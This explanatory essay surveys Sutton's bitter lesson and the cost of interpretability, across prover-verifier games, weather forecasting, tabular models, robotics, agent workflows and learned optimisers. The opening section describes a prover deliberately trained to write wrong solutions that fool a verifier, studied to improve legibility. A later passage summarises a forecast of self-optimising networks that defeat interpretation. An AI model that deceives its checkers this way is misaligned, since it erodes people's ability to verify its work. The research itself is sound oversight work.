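OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility* describes a model trained by rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from heavily trained models as on those from less trained ones.

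The remedy was a game between a large prover model and a much smaller verifier model. The prover was rewarded in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier was trained to tell the two apart. Over several rounds, people also got better at judging the honest solutions. The game worked with verifiers that had about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but the solutions were hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover.

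After training, the prover's solutions were as easy to check as before and much more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy for the prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone.

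Kim and Lee then nearly eliminated the tax in a smaller experiment by dividing the work between two models. They trained one only to solve problems and the other to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model that had to do both scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that the single model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap.

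If this holds up, people can have checkable answers with almost no loss of accuracy, though they need a second model. But as Kirchner and colleagues point out, a checkable proof can be valid whatever process produced it. Such a proof is enough to confirm that a sum is right, but it doesn't help anyone predict how the model will behave on a different problem, as an understood component would.

### Rudin's case for simple models

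Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies that a trade-off is normal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data is well prepared and comes as a table of meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. On records from one Florida county, a short list of rules predicted new arrests within two years about as accurately. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is

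- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A program learned these rules by searching through the possible lists, but anyone can still apply them by hand. Rudin adds that more complex learning methods have shown no clear advantage over simple ones on this kind of data.

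She also gives a reason to expect such results. On many datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple enough to read. Finding that model can take more computation and expert work than training an opaque one, so a readable model may need more development effort even when it loses little accuracy. Rudin thinks the extra work is worthwhile because people who can see what a model does will notice and correct errors in the data. She rejects explaining an opaque model afterwards, because an explanation that was right in every case could replace the model.

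The main reply is that people had already done the difficult part of her examples by turning a defendant's history into columns such as "earlier offences". A photograph is just pixels, and no short list of rules about pixels identifies a wolf. New arrests are also hard to predict from any record. For arrests, the permanent error E in the scaling formula is large and a simple model's error is already close to it, so a neural network has little to gain. A tie between the two models on arrests is therefore weak evidence about language or vision, where the removable error is large and more compute keeps reducing it.

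Despite the reply, Rudin's claim holds for tabular data, the domain where she makes it. Courts and hospitals do work from tables, and they have little reason to pay for an opaque model that is no more accurate. But general methods won their largest victories on raw data, where the measured penalties range from under one percentage point of accuracy for CRATE, the least understood of these models, to a hundredfold or more in compute for sparse transformers, the best understood. This gives some support to the premise that what made systems understandable also made them lose. The sparse transformer has no hand-written content, so readability itself seems to require the extra compute, at least by this method.

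### Arguments for AI that people understand

Nate Soares, writing as So8res, regards the loss of understanding as a historical accident with grave consequences. Early AI researchers sought a theory of how minds work but failed to find one, and most of their successors train enormous networks without looking for one. Soares proposes demanding tests of understanding, such as hand-writing a small program that does part of what previously only a trained network could do, or predicting a strange failure. The bracket circuit passes the second test, on a very small scale.

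The best argument for Soares's position is that opacity may itself hold models back. He expects the inside of a language model to be a mess of hacks and coincidences, and thinks that whoever untangled it could build a more capable system. If so, making models understandable would eventually improve their performance. The sparse transformers are evidence against this, since untangling made them far less efficient, but they had to stay readable throughout training. Soares has in mind people who understand the finished network and then design something better, which no one has done for a large model. He also thinks this would be dangerous, because the insights would make AI more powerful before they made it safe. A commenter on his post disputes the history and compares AI with the Wright brothers, who first built a capable glider, correcting the accepted aerodynamics with their own measurements,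 and then solved the problem of steering it quickly.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts Sutton's lesson and tries to use understanding of models in a way consistent with it. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, wants to inspect what a model is about to learn from each training example and keep only part of it. For example, ordinary training on a mathematics problem solved in pirate slang would make the model better at mathematics and more likely to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide the planned change to the weights into labelled parts, so that a person or another model can keep the mathematics and drop the slang.

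Goodfire argues that its method is consistent with the bitter lesson, because nobody writes rules into the network and the method uses more computation on a fully general procedure. That is a fair reading of Sutton, who objects to building in the contents of minds. The approach also avoids the hundredfold increase in computation that sparse training requires, since the network stays dense, and it can be useful with only partial understanding. But crude edits don't work well. If a program simply deletes the part of each update that teaches pirate slang, the network learns the slang by another route. Goodfire says that it has methods that avoid this, but that they mostly handle fairly simple behaviours so far. Its prediction of much better returns from scaling has not yet been confirmed. A network trained this way would be better controlled, but it would still not be made of understood components.

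Conjecture, an AI company in London, went further in the direction Sutton warns against. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), its founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour proposed building systems that reason as people do, in steps people can follow, with as few opaque parts as possible and each as limited as possible. They wanted a system to be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Sutton's first example is chess, where researchers who tried this approach lost out.

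That objection is weaker than it may seem, because Leahy and Alfour wanted a system that matches human ability and whose limits people know in advance, not the strongest possible system. Human scientists show that reasoning in explicit steps can achieve a great deal. Sutton's argument is about which method wins in the end, but a fixed target only requires that the understandable system reach it before levelling off. Deep Blue, which people could explain feature by feature, beat the world chess champion before other methods overtook it, whereas hand-built Go programs never came close to the level of a world champion.

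Two problems remain. The individual steps would probably still rely on language models, so people would understand how the parts fit together better than the parts themselves, as with OpenAI's hand-designed procedure for programming contests. The target also stays fixed only if competitors don't exceed it. A developer selling human-level work at 100 times the usual cost would have few customers once a rival offered something better for less, which is why Conjecture's founders have also campaigned for legal limits on more powerful AI.

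## Systems in use: where hand-built parts were replaced and where they remain

People who run forecasting services or hospitals choose between hand-built and learned systems for practical reasons, whatever they think of Sutton's argument. Their choices help test the common objection that the lesson holds only for certain kinds of task.

### Weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based forecasting system and a learned one side by side. The physics-based one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km across. It uses the equations for moving air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. Scientists add approximate formulas for clouds and gusts smaller than a box. The learned system, AIFS,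 is a neural network that contains none of these equations and instead learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from AIFS, its learned model, in February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead, are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based IFS. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, so its rain forecast for day six is about as good as a physics-based one for day five or five and a half. Learned models also run in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

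However, the IFS is still getting better. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other since 2011. As with Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, people were still improving the hand-built system when a learned one overtook it.

AIFS does worse than the IFS in some respects. It predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but tends to make them too weak. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports worse temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS works at a resolution of 31 km, and the IFS remains indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. But the learned system is taking over more of the forecasting. In 2026, ECMWF added learned forecasts of waves and snow cover, and both were better than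 those of the latest IFS.

### Record heat

Researchers disagree about whether physics-based models still predict extreme weather better than learned models do. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that learned models underestimated how often temperature records would be broken, and by how much. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that such studies compare different kinds of forecast. Many learned models are trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas the physics-based forecast in these comparisons is a single possible outcome.

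Suppose the record is 38°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C. The average is 37°C, so even a perfect model that predicts averages will not forecast a record. A single physics-based run will show 40°C about half the time. If researchers examine only the days when the record was broken, the single run looks better, although it contains less information.

Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They used land temperatures from 2022 and two learned systems, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble that had gone through EMOS, a simple statistical method that corrects the average and spread of a forecast. The percentages in the first two columns are improvements on the uncorrected IFS three days ahead, and the last column covers a range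 of lead times:

| System | Overall temperature score | Score for predicting records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

Both learned systems beat the physics-based one, IFS, on record heat. But correcting the IFS output with EMOS, a method far simpler than a neural network, removes much of the difference. WeatherNext2's overall error is about 13% lower than that of the corrected IFS (0.75/0.86), and WeatherGen's is only about 3% lower (0.83/0.86). This is a fairer estimate of what a forecaster loses by using physics, because weather services normally correct raw output before publishing it.

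The study covers only heat in a single year. Earlier case studies found that learned models underestimate the strongest winds in storms, and AIFS's weak cyclones suggest the same. Averaging may also explain part of this, as may AIFS's coarser resolution.

### The starting state

Every forecast begins with an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment, although instruments measure only scattered parts of it. ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation, in which the IFS makes a short forecast and a program adjusts it to better match new readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. According to ECMWF, the 2026 version of the learned ensemble starts from the IFS's estimate and was not trained directly on observations. The learned systems that Wessel and colleagues tested also start from ECMWF's estimates. AIFS shows that a network can replace the equations that carry a forecast forward,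 but it still relies on physics for its starting point and training data.

Researchers are now trying to replace this step as well. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes two systems, GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather, designed to forecast directly from observations without the hand-designed steps in between. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) uses raw observations to improve a global learned model. Systems that train directly on observations used to perform worse because the readings are noisy and sparse. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) reports closing that gap with ObsCast, which uses neither a physics-based model nor its reconstructions of past weather. ECMWF aims to combine the strengths of the two approaches rather than drop physics (*Newsletter No. 187*, 2026).

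An early fault in AIFS shows the drawback of a model whose rules forecasters cannot read. ECMWF (2026) reports that AIFS performed very well at first, then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "rain pox". AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall, and an upgrade to the IFS had changed the soil moisture in the starting state. ECMWF corrected the starting values and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight, which also improved its scores slightly. The IFS also has faults, but its programmers chose how soil and rain affect each other and can look up the formula. The wrong link in AIFS did no harm until the inputs changed, so good average scores did not reveal it.

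### Tables

Neural networks long had trouble with tables, such as a bank's list of loans with columns for income and debt. Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, usually did better. For example, the first tree might predict that a house will sell for €300,000 when it actually sells for €340,000. The next tree learns from many such errors and might raise the prediction for similar houses by €15,000. A third learns from the errors that remain, and so on for several hundred trees.

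The success of boosted trees is only a partial exception to the bitter lesson. Nobody writes their rules by hand, and the same program works for loans and hospital records, so they are a general learning method. They are also hard to understand, because a person can read one small tree but not the sum of several hundred. Most of the human knowledge is in the data columns, which people chose and defined.

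TabPFN, the network trained on artificial tables, takes a whole table of solved cases plus a new row and predicts the row's missing entry without further training. According to Rezaee's review, it beats boosted trees on small datasets and matches systems that automatically tune and combine many models, while running about 230 times faster. Its successors handle tables of up to 10,000 rows.

Boosted trees are still in use, however. Rezaee cites comparisons on 142 datasets, some of which tested models on later periods or different groups from those in the training data. Pretrained table models did best on small and medium datasets where the test data resembled the training data. On the others, trees and other networks did as well or better. TabPFN also still relies on human assumptions, because people choose what kinds of artificial tables to generate, but those assumptions are about tables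 in general rather than loans or patients.

### When the world changes

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that Sutton's lesson holds only where the environment is stable. The rules of Go and the physics of the atmosphere do not change, so more data and compute keep helping. In medicine and finance, guidelines, record-keeping and markets change, and a large network may learn patterns that soon stop being true. Lukas thinks a simple model built on a few facts chosen by experts does better in these fields.

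The argument depends on how long data stays useful. Lukas estimates that a model predicting deaths in intensive care loses half its advantage over a naive baseline in about three years. A hospital that records 7,000 stays a year would then have about 21,000 that still reflect current practice, and cheaper computers would not give it any more. For fraud, where criminals adapt, he estimates less than a year. Sutton relies on the falling price of compute and says little about data that expires, which is a gap in his argument.

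Lukas's evidence is weaker than his argument. He scored 15 fields for stability and found that the score predicted whether simple or complex models would win in 13 of them. But in the ten unstable fields, the "winner" was usually the model whose accuracy fell least, even if the other was still more accurate. In his own test on intensive care, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of nine measurements such as age and heart rate) competed with a neural network. The scores are the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived:

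| Period | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

Lukas counts this as a win for the simple model, although the network was more accurate in every period. Changes in medicine may also explain little of the network's fall from 0.954. If that figure comes from the records it trained on, much of the fall is due to overfitting, meaning the network had memorised details of individual patients.

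Simple models score better on the new data in six of the ten unstable fields, worse in three and the same in one. The six include a near-tie for loan defaults, at 0.674 to 0.671, and a clear win for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, where a three-item checklist called qSOFA scored 0.74 and a widely used commercial program 0.63. Even by this count, a simple model is often no less accurate. Understood components are also easiest to defend in these unstable fields, as Rudin argued for criminal records, because a doctor can apply a three-item checklist and notice when it no longer fits the patients.

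### Specialised structure in nine kinds of data

The widest survey of where built-in structure remains is Rezaee's August 2026 review. It covers tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, databases of linked facts, 3D scans and protein structure. Rezaee ran 13 sets of literature searches for the years 2016 to 2026, kept 186 papers, and asked which part of each system handled the structure. That part could be a language model, a separate program the model called, or a specialised network that passed its output to the model.

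Rezaee also separates describing a structure from using it. A graph is a set of points joined by links, such as people and their friendships, and it stays the same however someone lists the links. Language models can explain this fluently. But with the same model, graph and question, changing how the text described the graph changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. In time-series forecasting, scrambling the order of past values barely changed the predictions of three well-known systems built on language models, although forecasts depend on that order.

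Such cases support Rezaee's view that developers have relocated specialised structure. The review's strongest counterexamples are systems that did well without such structure:

- **MoLFormer** learned from 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, with no diagram of which atoms are joined. It beat networks designed around such diagrams on several tests of molecular properties.
- **SimKGC** fills in missing facts in databases, such as which country a city belongs to. It beat methods built around the structure of the database, but it could also read text descriptions that those methods did not receive.
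- **TabLLM** turns each row of a table into a sentence. It does well with only a handful of solved examples, because the language model already knows something about the subject. Boosted trees overtake such models as the examples accumulate.

MoLFormer is the most important of the three for Sutton's argument. Smaller models that take the same strings as input represent rings and branches in molecules poorly, and their developers added the missing structure by hand. MoLFormer suggests that enough data can make up for at least part of that missing structure.

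The review has several weaknesses. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and an independent check of the screening rule found only moderate agreement (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). About 40% of the sources had no confirmed peer-reviewed publication. Coverage is uneven, with 21 references on graphs and only one on code. A more serious problem is missing research. Rezaee looked for studies that scaled up a language model and a matching specialised design together and measured the difference between them, but found none. The review can show where developers put specialised structure during this decade, but not whether they will still need it with a hundred times the compute.

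In some systems, a language model now chooses the specialised tool, a job that engineers used to do. MLE-STAR, which Rezaee describes, finds existing machine-learning models and refines them by experiment. It still uses specialised models, but no person selects or adjusts them. It won medals in 64% of the data-science competitions its developers tried.

A system can remain specialised without relying on hand-coded knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that, as computation grows, engineers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structure, but the system will still benefit from specialising in proteins. AIFS is similar in that it predicts only the weather, but its designers did not have to write down how air moves.

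### Robots

Robotics lacks the data that made learning succeed elsewhere. Language models learn from text that people had already written, but nobody had recorded billions of hours of robots doing tasks such as folding laundry. The dispute is over whether developers can collect enough data.

The optimists include Sergey Levine, a founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In an interview with Patel, he predicted that robots will gather their own data once they are good enough to do useful work, and then improve with use. He said this could begin very soon, and sooner for robots with narrower jobs. His colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that limited intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has. They expect varied data and larger models to work for robots as they did for language and vision.

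A rough calculation shows why they find this plausible. If 1,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would record two million hours annually, about three times the audio that OpenAI used to train Whisper. But a robot may learn less from an hour of folding shirts than a speech recogniser learns from an hour of varied speech, and buying and repairing the robots costs money.

Developers can also use substitutes such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers. Levine argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that these can supplement data from real robots but cannot replace it, because a person has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the real task. That decision is built-in knowledge, and it may be wrong. Readers who replied to Levine raised several objections:

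- A tennis player acquires most skills in drills, and needs real matches mainly at the end.
- Simulations may improve faster than the models that train on them.
- Demonstrations by a person steering a robot also contain human assumptions, since the robot learns to work as that person does.
- Some constraints, such as symmetries and conservation laws, are facts about the world that a robot should not ignore.

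The drills objection is a good one if the practice resembles the real task. But a simulator can get the movement of a robot's arm nearly right and still be wrong about friction, which matters a great deal for picking up a wet glass.

Working robots have so far produced little of the data expected from them. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, Levine said that most robotic learning systems still rely mainly on human demonstrations. He presented methods that let robots improve from their own experience on the job. Learning has become the leading approach to general-purpose robots, but it is not yet clear that data and compute are enough to replace hand-built parts in robotics.

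### Workflows around language models

Companies that adopted language models often wrote procedures for them. In a typical workflow, the model makes a plan, writes the code, has a second model review it, and runs the tests. People design these steps and can explain them, so the workflow is often the only understood part of the system.

Several writers reported in 2026 that newer models make such workflows unnecessary. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admits he was wrong to expect that people would have to organise teams of AI agents as managers organise staff. His main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI set the goals, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. Its Codex system passed the best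 ideas between groups, and the agents in each group organised the rest themselves.

*The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (Zmiev, 2026) lists workflows that programmers adopted and the models that made each one pointless. For example, reasoning models made it unnecessary to tell a model to think step by step. Zmiev adds that people often keep using a workflow for months after it stops helping.

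Most of this is anecdote, but Zmiev also cites some tests. Dan Luu had agents write a version of Zstd, a file-compression program, and tried 26 different instructions about how to test their work. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and several popular sets of instructions did worse. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, a nearly bare program for running a model matched or beat the elaborate ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. These tests support the claim that many workflows no longer help, although some of the instructions Luu tried may have helped.

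In the programming contests, by contrast, Nvidia's GenCorrect helped a strong model even though it is also a hand-designed procedure. This is probably because GenCorrect gives the model the scores of its earlier attempts, which the model cannot work out by thinking. A rule such as "write the tests first" only gives advice, which a good model either already knows or has reason to ignore. This would also explain why Zmiev still sees a use for asking customers what they want, since a model can't work that out alone. He limits his claim to the strongest models and accepts that many workflows still help small ones, much as the smaller Ring-Zero model needed a reward that the larger one did not.

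When a company drops a workflow, it loses a record of who decided what and in which order. The agents' messages are a poor substitute because there are 2.7 million of them. A person who spent ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours, or nearly four working years.

### Software that people still write as rules

Nielsen's examples of operating systems and pocket calculators are the clearest cases where learning has not replaced hand-built parts. Learning a rule has no benefit when people can already state it exactly and apply it with little computation. A processor adds two numbers in a single step and gets the right answer every time. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each word needs about 200 billion operations to produce one word of its answer, and the answer might be wrong.

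AI has changed who writes this software. Zmiev reports that after Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5, many programmers he knew had it write 70–80% of their code, so new software can no longer safely be assumed to be written by hand. But although the model is a learned system, it writes ordinary programs made of explicit instructions, which a person can read and which give the same result whoever typed them.

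A program written by a model is no longer hand-designed, but in principle it can be just as legible. In practice, programmers may understand it much less, because they can use it without studying it. A programmer who writes a function normally understands it on the day it is finished, whereas one who accepts a function from a model may never have read it.

### Four conditions

Four conditions distinguish most cases where learning replaced hand-built parts from those where hand-built parts remain. Learning needs a goal that a program can measure, plentiful data or a good simulation, and a stable environment. Hand-built parts do well where people can state the relevant knowledge exactly.

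| Case | Measurable goal | Plentiful data or simulation | Stable environment | Exact knowledge | What people use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rules, but not good play | Learned evaluation, hand-designed search |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Mostly | The equations, but not small clouds | Both, with learned models gaining |
| Risk of death in hospital | Partly | Limited | No | Little | Simple scores and learned models |
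| Household robots | Partly | Not yet | No | The mechanics, but not the household | Learned models, mainly from demonstrations |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete | Explicit rules |

Arithmetic meets all three conditions for learning, yet an explicit rule still works better, so exact knowledge can outweigh those conditions. In weather forecasting, exact knowledge is not enough. Physicists have known the equations of moving air since the nineteenth century, but no computer can solve them for every gust and droplet, so the IFS has to approximate. A network can learn a better approximation from the same history. The fourth condition should therefore be that people can state the knowledge exactly and a computer can apply it in full. Chess does not meet this condition, because the rules determine the best move but no machine can search far enough to find it in most positions. Molecular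 symmetry meets it more easily, though the extra calculation sometimes cancels the benefit.

The conditions can also change. Go programs first learned from records of human games and later from games they played against themselves. Working robots may similarly make household robotics less dependent on human demonstrations. Hospital practice seems harder to stabilise, since doctors will keep changing their treatments, partly in response to the predictions themselves. The cases are also easier to sort in hindsight. In 2015, someone applying the same four conditions might well have grouped weather with arithmetic, as a field where the equations were known and learning had little to add.

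## Does the pattern predict AI designed by AI?

Chess evaluations, speech recognisers and weather models now learn what people once wrote by hand, but people still design most of the machinery that does the learning. They choose how a network's units connect and write the rule that turns an error into a change in the weights. Some researchers think the history behind the bitter lesson predicts that learning will replace these designs too. If it does, people may understand neither what an AI system has learned nor how it learned it.

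### From learned features to learned designs

Two months after Sutton's essay appeared, Clune (2019) extended its argument in *AI-GAs*, describing a history in three stages. Researchers first try to write a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they write some of the parts and let a program learn how to combine them, as the ImageNet entrants did with SIFT. Finally, when they have enough data and compute, they let the program learn everything, and the learned system usually performs better and adapts more easily to new tasks.

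Clune expects the machinery of learning to go through the same stages. He calls a program that learns all of it an AI-generating algorithm, and divides the work into three "pillars":

- learning the architecture, meaning how the network's units connect
- learning the rule by which the network learns
- generating the environments in which it trains, including the rewards and the order of the tasks.

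Clune also argues that the approach has already worked once. Evolution is a simple procedure that required no understanding of intelligence, and it produced human minds. But it needed an amount of computation he calls unfathomable, and nobody knows how much of that a cleverer procedure could avoid.

Clune thinks an AI-generating algorithm is more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, though he is very uncertain. He also expects hand-designed systems to remain ahead in the near to middle term, as SIFT was ahead of neural networks before 2012. That makes his forecast as hard to refute as Sutton's, because a defender can blame any current failure of learned designs on a shortage of compute.

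He accepts that people would probably not understand the inner workings of the resulting machine. But he suggests that a hand-designed machine would also be hard to understand. It would combine dozens or hundreds of parts, many of them opaque networks, and he asks readers to imagine debugging it.

Jacob Cannell's 2021 forum post, *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, gives a more pessimistic version. He describes a cycle in which researchers make their architectures more and more complex, then replace them with a simpler, more general one that relies more on training. He predicted that during the 2020s networks would begin to reorganise their own architectures and learning rules, and that attempts to interpret them would fail. He told a commenter that he was exploring something of a worst case and was not convinced that interpretability was doomed.

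When Clune and Cannell wrote, people still designed the leading architectures and the variants of gradient descent that trained them. (Gradient descent is the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error.) Automated architecture search was a mixed precedent. Architectures it found had the best scores on two image benchmarks in 2019, but the human-designed transformer then became dominant in much of the field. The forecast therefore depends on whether programs can find better learning methods than people.

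### A learning rule that a program found

A reinforcement-learning rule determines how an agent changes its behaviour after receiving a reward. Suppose an agent is estimating what a slot machine pays, and its rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payout. If every payout is 10 and the estimate starts at 0, a fraction of 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.7 after three tries, and a fraction of 0.5 gives 8.75. On a machine with erratic payouts, the larger fraction does worse because each unusual payout moves the estimate too far. A program could try many fractions on many machines and keep the one that earned the most. The agent's learning is the inner loop, and the program's search is the outer loop.

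DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers describe in Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, and in a paper in *Nature*, replaces the single fraction with a neural network called the meta-network. The discovery process works as follows:

1. A large population of agents plays different games. Each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance.
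2. In the inner loop, the meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the error that the agent's training should reduce. The agent's weights change accordingly.
3. In the outer loop, a program measures how well the agents play. It calculates which small change to the meta-network would have made them play better, and makes that change.
4. The process repeats. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first rule is useless and later ones improve.

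The researchers found one rule, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The researchers found a stronger rule, Disco103, by adding two more collections of environments to the training set.

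The better evidence comes from games that weren't used to discover either rule, such as the long dungeon adventure NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, because a rule could be fitted to the games used to discover it. Across its tests, DiscoRL beat the best existing rules or was competitive with them. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those used to discover it.

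Oh and colleagues can partly explain the rule. The predictions that had no meaning at first came to track upcoming events, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions. That indicates what information the rule uses, but not why it makes a particular change to an agent. A hand-designed rule can usually be written as a few equations, so the search replaced a component that people understood with one they understand only in part.

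The researchers still chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, the games, and the gradient method that improves the meta-network. The process can find any rule that this design can express, if a series of small improvements leads to it. A fundamentally different idea about how to learn might require a person to redesign the meta-network first. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) attempted an earlier version in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and called it an open question whether a program could discover alternatives to the field's basic concepts. DiscoRL's new predictions are a step toward such alternatives, but they supplement predictions of a familiar kind.

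### A learned optimiser

DiscoRL succeeded in games. The nearest equivalent for ordinary neural networks is a learned optimiser, and the largest attempt at one had much poorer results.

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. In the simplest one,

new weight = old weight − α × gradient

where the gradient measures how the error changes as the weight increases, and α is a step size that a person chooses. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares.

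In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the formula with a network. For each block of weights in the model, one part of VeLO takes in summaries such as the average gradient, the current error and how much of training is complete. It uses them to create a tiny network, with four units in each layer, that computes the change to each weight. The Google team trained VeLO by making small random changes to it, using each variant to train complete models, and adjusting VeLO towards the variants whose models had the lowest final error.

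Training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months, or roughly four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's AI chips. If VeLO halved the compute needed for the training runs that used it, it would save that much compute after being used in runs that would otherwise have taken 8,000 TPU-months in total.

VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small tasks in the team's own benchmark, and more than four times faster on about half of them. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with different settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

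VeLO lost this advantage on larger models, falling behind hand-designed optimisers above about 500 million weights. Few of the models it had practised on had as many as 25 million. When the team used it to train a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser. It also deteriorated on runs longer than 200,000 steps. With one of two training methods, it failed to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the robot learned to stand still instead.

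Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It*, independently retested VeLO on four standard tasks against five hand-designed optimisers with their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training error on only one task and was not faster overall. It also needs some tuning, which its designers had hoped to avoid, because the user must specify in advance how many steps the training will take. When the researchers set this to the number of steps that fit the full time limit, VeLO reached the training target on a molecule task but missed it on an advertising-click task. With three-quarters of that number, the results were reversed.

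People still design optimisers by hand. Muon, one of the best known recent ones, dates from 2024. It adjusts the update to each block of weights so that its strength is similar in every direction, which keeps a few directions from dominating. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a language model with a trillion weights, about 2,000 times the size at which VeLO began to fall behind. Nobody has tested a learned optimiser against Muon with equal effort on both, so these examples are evidence about adoption, not about which approach is better in the long run.

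VeLO is harder to understand than hand-designed optimisers. Metz and colleagues write that learned optimisers are often even more inscrutable than them. Their experiments showed that VeLO had learned to start with small steps and to reduce them again near the end of training, as human experts do. Its step sizes also differed by up to a factor of a million between blocks of weights, which was not true of any hand-designed optimiser they examined. They could describe this behaviour but not derive it from VeLO's weights.

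### Search that produces readable code

Search can produce readable results. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches through computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. An evaluator, a scoring program that the user normally supplies, tests the new versions, and the system keeps the best for further rewriting. This is the kind of search and learning that Sutton recommends, but the programs it produces are ordinary code.

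Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AI system of the same name found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The system also made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of their successors.

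The 1% saving also indicates the limits of such improvements. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for roughly 5% of the training time. Even making it instantaneous could have saved no more than that. Larger gains would require changes to more of the system.

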